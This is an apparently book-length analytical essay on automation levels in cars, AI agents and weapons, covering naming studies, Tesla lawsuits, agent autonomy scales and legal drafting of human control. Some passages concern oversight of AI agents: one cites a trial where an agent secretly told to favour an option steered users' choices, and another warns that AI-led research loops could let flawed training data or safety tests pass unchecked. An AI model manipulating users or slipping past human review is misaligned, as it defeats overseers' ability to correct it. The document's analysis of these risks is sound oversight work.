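People did best with terms near the ends of the scale. Seppelt and colleagues therefore proposed describing automation to the public with only two words. "Driving" would cover technology that requires someone in the driver's seat, and "riding" would cover technology that can work with no driver in the vehicle. The idea is appealing, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't test it.

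The two words would convey the most important duty and would usually err on the side of caution. For example, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature would count as "driving", although the person may read a book while it is on. A description of a Level 3 car would still need to explain the takeover request, because the two words don't cover when the person has to stop reading and take over. For a Level 2 car, "you are driving" is probably the best short description.

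### What surveys can show about behaviour

The naming survey shows what people infer from a word, but not whether the word changes how they drive, when they also have warnings, experience and the sight of other traffic to guide them. IIHS mentions three fatal Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car hadn't detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Those drivers may have trusted the system because of its name or because of months of uneventful driving.

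Surveys of owners are closer to real use, but they rely on people's own accounts, and some owners will have forgotten or hidden their lapses. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, many regular users said they had suddenly had to take over, sometimes while doing something they weren't supposed to. Owners also chose their cars. A quarter of the Autopilot owners were under 35, while most Super Cruise owners were over 50, so a difference between the two groups might come from age rather than the name or the system.

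IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a later survey of 1,260 owners, suggests that people learn from how a car behaves as well as from what they believe about it. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered a little within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring the car. Most owners thought their system stayed on, whether or not it did.

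The owners then watched a video of a car overtaking a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. Those whose systems actually allowed shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the truck was weaving. Asking owners only how they thought their system worked would have missed this difference. But the owners were still only stating their intentions, and they were in no danger when they answered.

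A company could run a stronger test by giving two groups of drivers the same car under different names, then recording where they look and how quickly they respond to a hazard. Until it has done that, it can use a survey to reject a bad name but not to show that a name is safe.

### The disputes over Tesla's names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought the main official case against Tesla's names. It objected to "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a 2021 statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed a driver's supervision throughout.

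According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. The company also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech.

An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. The electric-car news site Electrek (2026) quotes the judge as saying the name followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted the findings but softened the penalty. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the dealer licence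 only if Tesla failed to deal with "Autopilot" within 60 days.

On 17 February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* reported that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither licence would be suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which satisfied the DMV. The new name still does poorly on the analogy test, because "Full Self-Driving" suggests that the person is riding, while "Supervised" means that the person is driving.

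Tesla also sued to overturn the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser and had never proved that consumers were confused. The IIHS survey is some evidence of confusion, at least about "Autopilot", but its respondents weren't necessarily Tesla customers, and they heard the name without the explanations a buyer would get. The suit appears to be unresolved.

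### The Benavides verdict

The best-known court case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that two people were standing beside. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

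In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer had told the jury that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed its willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

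Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict. Among other things, it objected that the jury had heard about public claims that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed, and several organisations filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined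 by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal appears to be pending.

The argument about the driver's responsibility is serious, since McGee chose to look for the phone. But a driver who bends down at 62 mph is relying on something, and the jury evidently thought Tesla was partly responsible for that reliance. The 33% is Tesla's whole share of the blame, so it doesn't show how much was due to the name and how much to the car's design.

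Tesla has done better against groups of buyers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue together over the company's self-driving claims. The court did so because there wasn't proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court didn't decide that the statement was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

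This ruling gives a company's critics a reason to focus on the product name, which every buyer sees, rather than on a sentence on a website. It also gives the company a reason to choose that name carefully.

### Picking a name

A descriptive name is usually safer than an analogy. "Lane and distance assist" is dull, but it describes what the feature does and implies that the driver does the rest. If the marketing department wants a livelier name, the designer can show only the name to a few hundred people who don't know the product and ask what they could safely stop doing while the feature is on. If many of them name a duty that the driver still has, the company should change the name, because fewer people will read a warning in the manual than will see the name.

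A misleading analogy is easier to correct than a misleading name, because a sentence has room for the exception. "It holds the lane like a horse on a loose rein, but it doesn't see everything a horse would, so keep watching the road" is clumsy but accurate. The exception should be in the same sentence as the analogy, so that a salesperson is less likely to leave it out.

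## Grading AI agents

A short name such as "lane and distance assist" can describe a driving feature because the feature does one job. An AI agent may fix a program and then book a restaurant, so a short name can't cover what it does, and people have gone back to numbered scales. Some scales are based on the user's role, some on a comparison with self-driving cars, and some on how much of a task the agent completes, so the same agent can get a different number on each.

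### Three scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. Their running example is a request for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What control the user has |
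|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Plans the work and starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
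| 4 | Approver | Does the work, and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Supplies passwords, and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Completes the report alone | Can read a log and press an emergency off switch |

The step from collaborator to consultant probably reduces the user's control the most. A collaborator can take over the work at any moment, while a consultant may have to send the agent a message and wait for it to respond. The scale also doesn't show whether a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. The "operator" of a Level 1 agent may therefore be a machine.

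Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy by analogy with the driving levels, but treat it as only one of four dimensions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the others as efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The four dimensions form an "agentic profile", which avoids some of the problems with using a single number. An agent that sorts a mailbox and one that trades currencies might both run unattended but would have different profiles.

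The third scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to track automation, and it breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks are too broad for AI research, so Epoch AI, a research group, made its own list of more than sixty, in six categories. One subcategory, for example, covers watching a training run, catching problems and getting the run back on course. Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task:

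- **0:** People don't use AI for it.
- **1, marginal:** AI is occasionally convenient, but doesn't change how people do the work.
- **2, assists:** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
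- **5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. The ratings also describe a task rather than a product, so two agents that do the same task equally well get the same rating even if only one has a stop button.

### One coding agent, three grades

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and changing software. By default, it asks for approval before changing a file or running a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users can instead choose an automatic mode, in which a separate program checks each action for signs of danger, such as deleting many files at once. They can also turn off all permission checks, which Anthropic advises only in an isolated environment.

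Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge for postage twice. Someone applying the three scales might grade the agent as follows.

| How the user runs the agent | User's role | Driving analogy | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and approves every change and command | 2, collaborator | Level 2: the user has to watch | 4, leads |
| Uses automatic mode, does other work and answers when the agent asks | 4, approver | Level 3: the user has to be ready | 4, leads |
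| Turns off the checks on an isolated machine and looks at the result next morning | 4, or 5 if the user has only an off switch | Level 4: the agent copes alone within a limited domain | 4, leads |

The last column is the same in every row because each time the agent fixes the fault from a one-sentence request and a person approves the result. The rating would fall to 3 if the user dictated each change, and rise to 5 if the shop published the fix without anyone looking at it.

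The user's role changes most between the first two rows, and the role names can be misleading in the top row. The user there approves everything, but is closer to a collaborator than an "approver" because they see each change as it comes and can edit the code directly. Feng and colleagues use "approver" for someone who hears from the agent only about obstacles and important steps.

As with a car, the driving grade depends on what the maker expects of the user. If the maker wrote in the manual that users must watch the agent throughout automatic mode, the second row would drop to Level 2 without any change to the software.

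The agent in the bottom row could be a 4 on all three scales. A buyer who reads "Level 4 agent" therefore can't tell whether a person approves the important steps, whether the agent can work without anyone, or whether it does most of the work. The scale based on the user's role is the most useful of the three for checking human control, because it comes closest to recording who has authority. Epoch AI's rubric suits someone tracking how work is changing across a company.

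### Testing the driving analogy

SAE can divide driving into steering, braking, watching the road and so on because every driver does the same task. An agent's task depends on the request. A request to fix a postage fault has a fairly clear end, but an agent told to make a shop more profitable might change prices, write to suppliers or redesign the checkout. A single level would have to cover all of these, even though the shop's owner might let the agent change prices freely but want to approve every letter to a supplier.

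An agent's domain also changes more easily than a car's. A car approved only for dry motorways keeps that limit throughout a journey, but an agent's domain consists largely of the files, accounts and tools it can use, and the user can add to these in seconds. When Anthropic studied why Claude Code stops work on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing passwords or other access. Each time the user agrees, the agent can do more than it could when it was graded.

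As a partial answer, Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. This is consistent with basing the certificate on the agent's tools, but users give agents new access much more often than any outside body could repeat its tests.

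Pulling over is even harder to translate. If the coding agent stops after renaming something in 30 of the 60 files that mention it, the program won't run. Software developers can discard the unfinished change because they keep earlier versions. But if an agent moving customer records between two databases stops after deleting the old copy and before writing the new one, there may be no earlier copy to restore. Stopping an agent also can't undo an email it has already sent.

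Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used a model to classify about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the classifying model lacked the full context of each one. Whether an agent can be stopped safely therefore depends mostly on what people build around it, such as backups, a delay before messages go out, or a test copy of the shop.

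Level 3 driving also assumes that the person taking over knows how to drive. Someone who can't program may supervise a coding agent well until they have to choose between two repairs. Anthropic points out that people can test software before releasing it, while in some other fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Asking someone without that expertise to take over would be like handing the wheel to a passenger who has never driven.

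In one respect, though, the analogy makes agents look harder to control than they are. An agent that stops to ask a question can usually wait for the answer, so its user doesn't face the time limit that makes Level 3 driving difficult.

The question worth keeping from the analogy is whether the user must watch the agent, must be ready to step in, or can leave. The answer should name the task and the tools, because a level number alone suggests that the answer stays the same when they change, which isn't true of agents.

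### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, also object that scales modelled on the driving levels often combine an agent's technical ability with the freedom it is allowed. Organisations keep the two separate for people. An engineer may be capable of approving a purchase but still need a manager's signature.

All six authors work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they wrote their framework for its internal reviews. It grades capability and permission separately.

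| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | "Hands on": start each small task themselves |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | "Instructions on": take the advice or not, and carry out any action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": supervise, with approval, a way back or another safeguard for each action |
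| 4 | Work out the steps from a goal | "Mind on": set goals and limits, but don't approve steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | "Mind off": set policy |

Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can receive. They then choose a permission level by asking how much harm the agent could do, whether people could reverse that harm and who would be responsible for it. If the risk is too high even at the lowest permission level, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

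The first of the company's two example systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates them, works out the cause and starts a repair job, so its capability is level 4. A bad repair job could corrupt other data downstream, so the system's permission is level 3, and a person watches the results and approves the consequential steps.

The second system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells. It can plan and use tools, so its capability is level 3, but it is only allowed to advise. A mistake in choosing equipment can endanger people and is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

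The first case also shows why reviewers should grade the whole system. Each component agent has a capability of only 3, but the system shows level 4 behaviour when a supervising agent links them. A company that checked the components one at a time would set the ceiling too low, or not notice that it had to decide about permission.

Zheng and colleagues partly justify letting the data system act by saying that its repairs are reversible. But they warn that a bad repair can introduce errors silently, and people can't reverse an error until they notice it. Anyone who calls a repair reversible should therefore say who would notice an error and how long that would take.

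The ceiling is more doubtful. High capability doesn't justify high permission, but some agents with low capability can safely have it. In this framework, an agent that can only recognise patterns may act only when a person calls on it. Yet the electronic trigger that shuts down a nuclear reactor has almost no intelligence and acts before anyone can approve. Zheng and colleagues could say that such a trigger isn't an agent, but Feng and colleagues argue that even an agent with modest abilities can safely work alone if the task is simple and well defined. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator and runs in the background all day.

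Feng and colleagues also want to separate autonomy from capability, but their proposed test for autonomy partly mixes the two again, because it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much control its user has. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and grades it Level 5 if it succeeds at enough of the work. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. An agent that has to stop and ask would fail the first round, as it should. But a very able agent that never needs to be paused would be graded Level 5, where users have only an off switch, even if its user could pause it at any time.

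A written permission also differs from a technical limit. If an agent has the password to a live database, a rule that limits it to giving advice works only if the agent follows it. The field-report system doesn't carry out actions on physical or production systems, which is a firmer restriction. For each permission, a reviewer should ask what would happen if the agent ignored it.

### What users do with the settings

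An AI agent's maker can choose its default settings, but users can change them. Anthropic measured how users do this in Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

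Experienced users check fewer of Claude's actions beforehand than new users do, but they interrupt more often, in about one turn in 11 compared with one in 20. A *turn* is a stretch of work that lasts from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Instead of approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, they let the agent work and intervene when it goes wrong.

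This is plausible, but the figures don't establish that experienced users supervise better. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to go on alone. The two rates also cover all interactive sessions, so they don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. The sample included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February, a user had to average about five a day, and people who used Claude that much may have worked differently from the start.

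The length of uninterrupted work varied even more. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed.

A single level for Claude Code would hide all of this. A level based on the default setting would suggest that the user approves each step, but that was wrong for over 40% of the most experienced users' sessions. One based on the typical turn would suggest that the user is back in charge within a minute, and one based on the longest turns would suggest that the user is away for 45 minutes. All three would describe the same product. Its maker can state which settings exist and what each allows, but only records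 of use show which ones people choose.

The agent affects the amount of supervision too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That is encouraging, although Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People may supervise complex work less because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

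These numbers are already old for such a fast-changing product. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the estimated value of the typical task, based on pay for similar freelance jobs, rose by about 25%. So even a user who never changed the settings may have been delegating larger jobs by the end.

The change has gone further inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Nobody can read and approve each action at that scale, so "the user's role" increasingly means the role of whoever set up the agents and of the few people who review what monitoring systems flag.

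### Adding up the grades

Companies have begun to combine grades for many tasks into one figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It uses Epoch AI's rubric for the first measure. Pistillo and colleagues quote the finding that Claude "leads" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at "collaborates" or above, and none of the work measured is fully autonomous.

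The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade.

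This is a serious attempt to measure something that most companies only describe, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the model under study did the grading. Second, the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement, so if much of the work was just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large share across. Third, outsiders have trouble checking the wider picture. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

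The share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, either. If AI finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)), assuming equal tasks done one after another. In practice AI also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be much higher.

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different problem, which is that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people lead 74 tasks and AI leads 26. If AI then runs 100 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads 126 of 200 tasks, or 63%, even though people still lead the same 74.

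Pistillo and colleagues object to the aggregate share because it can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. In an invented example, a company has ten projects, each made up of the same ten types of task, from choosing a question to writing up the result. AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks.

| | Spread thinly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Share that AI leads | 26% | 26% |
| AI-led tasks in each project | 3 in six projects, 2 in four | 10 in two projects, 1 in six, none in two |
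| AI-led tasks of each type | 3 out of 10 for six types, 2 out of 10 for four | The same |
| Projects that AI leads throughout | None | Two |

In the first company, people closely direct or do at least seven tasks in every project, so they have many chances to notice if a project goes wrong. In the second, people at most supervise and approve the work in two of the projects. If those two produce the training data for the next model and the tests of its safety, a mistake in one could pass through the other without anyone having closely directed or done the work in either.

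A breakdown by type of task wouldn't distinguish the two companies, because they also look identical in the third row. Pistillo and colleagues ask for that breakdown and for a flag on any line of research in which AI leads every task. In this example, only the flag reveals the difference. A company that already grades its tasks could add the flag with little extra work by recording which project each task belongs to.

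They call such a project a closed loop, which is slightly too strong, because a person still approves the output at the rubric's "leads" level. That approval may be a weak check, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agent was secretly told to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. The figure needs to be compared with how often people would choose the same option anyway, but it is a reason to check what the approvers of an AI-led project reject.

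The flag would still be the same for a small project and a huge one. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report what agents can use without asking permission, especially computing power. An AI-led project that can use one machine for an hour matters little, but one that can start a large training run on its own needs a person who can refuse permission.

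## Writing the degree of control into a rule

A person's power to refuse permission to a machine has to be written in words that an inspector or a court can apply. Drafters have four main options: cite a numbered level of automation, name a human role, set a general standard such as "meaningful" control, or set a measurable requirement. Most rules combine them, and an organisation can formally comply with any of them while nobody has much control.

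| Wording | Example | What an inspector can enforce | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered level | "Level 3 cars must monitor the driver" | The duties attached to the level, once the maker has declared it | Declare a lower level |
| Named role | "User-in-charge" | Who answers for what, and when | Give the role to someone who can't do the job |
| General standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | That a review took place | Write a justification |
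| Measurable requirement | "At least ten seconds" | The number | Meet the number in conditions unlike real use |

### Citing a level

A rule that cites a level can be short because the number stands for a whole set of definitions. China's binding standard for Levels 3 and 4 uses levels this way, but it also needs other limits. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard excludes automated parking, so it does not cover a Level 4 parking feature. An inspector can check that a car declared as Level 3 monitors its driver's readiness. Checking that the declared level is correct is harder, because the level depends on what the maker intended.

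A maker may be tempted to declare a lower level of automation than the product suggests. UN Regulation No. 171 leaves the driver fully responsible for controlling a car with a Level 2 assistance system, however many manoeuvres the maker adds to the system.

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects to this in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Frank Mütze, its automation specialist, points out that this driver has to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. This is an argument about the rule and not evidence from crashes, though the takeover experiments give it some support. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of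 a crash to protect the driver.

A drafter can reduce the problem by tying the duty to something visible in the product. A rule such as "Any system that lets the driver's hands leave the wheel for more than 15 seconds must track the driver's eyes" applies whatever level of automation the maker assigns to the system.

### Naming a role

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" rather than levels. A vehicle passes if its designers intended a feature to drive without anyone controlling or monitoring it, and if the feature can do so safely and legally in the intended places and circumstances. The government must be satisfied that the feature works before it authorises the vehicle. Each authorisation must state where the feature may be used, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a person in the vehicle.

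That person is the *user-in-charge*. UK Parliament defined the role by three conditions: an authorised feature is on, the person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, and the person is not controlling it. The user-in-charge generally has a driver's legal duties, but isn't criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives. These examples show how much depends on the exceptions.

| What happens | Does the user-in-charge commit an offence? |
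|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while the user reads | No |
| The car swerves onto the wrong side of the road, and the user takes over while it is still there | No, unless the user then drives worse than a careful and competent driver would |
| The user ignores a demand to take over, the time allowed runs out, and the car runs a red light | Yes, unless the cause was the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user |
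| The user is drunk | Yes, because the protection doesn't cover the driver's condition |
| The user tampers with the car so that the feature works on an unauthorised road, and it speeds | Yes |

The second row is unusually fair to the person. A rule that made drivers fully responsible from the moment they touched the wheel would punish them for the machine's mistake.

A user who claims the protection has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time allowed for taking over hadn't run out, which could be difficult without the car's data. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. If the company fails to do this, the government can issue compliance notices, fine it or suspend its authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory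 Framework* (2025).

Parliament also tried to ensure that someone always holds a role. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps a driver's legal duties until someone else takes over or the feature is off. If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator carries a sentence of up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

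The phrase "in position to exercise control" is the weak point, because someone asleep in the driver's seat arguably satisfies it. The Act guards against an unready user by setting requirements for the demand to take over. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including a person with a disability. The car must keep driving safely while it waits, give another alert when the time runs out, and be able to handle the situation if nobody responds. The time must be "long enough" for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds.

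The number will have to come from later rules. The UK Government's *Automated Vehicles*, its consultation on draft safety principles, leaves the rules on handover to the user-in-charge to other parts of the framework. No vehicle can be authorised until those principles take effect. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the Government aims to have the remaining legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The law defines the role well, but nobody can yet tell whether an ordinary user will have time to perform it.

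### Setting something to measure

The ten-second wait in UN Regulation No. 157 is easy to enforce because an inspector can time it. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved two broader instruments for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The new instruments rely much less on such numbers.

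GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which belong to separate treaties and take effect differently. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that countries in the first treaty, including the United States, are expected to start bringing some or all of a global regulation into national law, and must explain in writing if they can't. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If no more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

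The core requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers show this with a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an approval authority or assessor reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's legal summary, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the meeting records that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

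This makes sense because a car that drives itself through a city meets far more situations than any list of tests can cover, and a company could tune its system to pass the list. But an assessor now has to judge an argument instead of a measurement, and a company with a weak system and good writers may produce a convincing file. As some protection against that, the rules require manufacturers to undergo audits, record data and report how their cars perform after sale. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would also let assessors run their own tests inside, at the edge of and outside the conditions the car was designed for.

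Some provisions about the person can still be checked, such as the one on whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". The Netherlands, the UK, Canada and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance that divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Looking at one of these zones might be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. The rule is enforceable because a camera can check where someone's eyes point, but a person can look through a windscreen without taking anything in.

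GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May amendment that set the period for recording images at seven seconds before and after the trigger. If a demand to take over came ten seconds before a crash that triggered the recording, the images would miss the first three seconds of the driver's response. Other records would have to show what the driver did in those three seconds, which could matter a lot to a British user-in-charge trying to prove that the time for taking over hadn't run out.

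The guidance also shows how a measurable requirement can weaken during drafting. Manufacturers must do "sufficient" testing of how the system falls back when it can't continue. The European Commission proposed an explanation that encourages them to justify their choice of scenarios, but it removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing that number. Another Commission proposal partly makes up for this by encouraging calculations to justify the number of participants and warning against testing only engineers. Both proposals are guidance and create no new obligations.

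The rules classify features by whether they need a human for the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's explanation of the two classes, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. An ADSF-2 feature doesn't depend on a fallback user, even if someone is in the car. An assessor can therefore see directly from the class whether the design relies on a person. The drafting group has left remote assistance for a later phase, so the rules don't yet deal properly with the staff who advise a stranded taxi.

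### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

Weapons rules mostly use general standards, because governments want wording that covers everything from a naval gun to a drone. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

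The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper also distinguished judgment from control. A commander who sends a missile to find enemy ships in an empty stretch of sea may have exercised judgment, even though nobody can steer or recall the missile afterwards.

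The Pentagon can mainly enforce a procedure, which requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some of the design requirements are also fairly specific. A weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status, and switch functions on and off.

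But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts from that review some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. Patriot arguably qualifies, so a kind of weapon whose crews have already had too little time and information could go unreviewed. A department can also meet the standard on paper by writing a memo that explains why a few seconds of human attention were appropriate.

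Campaigners prefer the term *meaningful human control*, which the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. It sounds stricter, but it too needs a definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons, and they extended this to machines with two conditions:

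- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** Its actions can be traced to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 failed the tracking condition. Its commanders had an overwhelming reason not to fire on a friendly aircraft, but the system's classification didn't respond to the fact that the Tornado was friendly. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The crew had learned to trust the system, so they may not have understood its limits well enough. A designer or commander who knew how often it misclassified aircraft might satisfy the condition if they also accepted responsibility.

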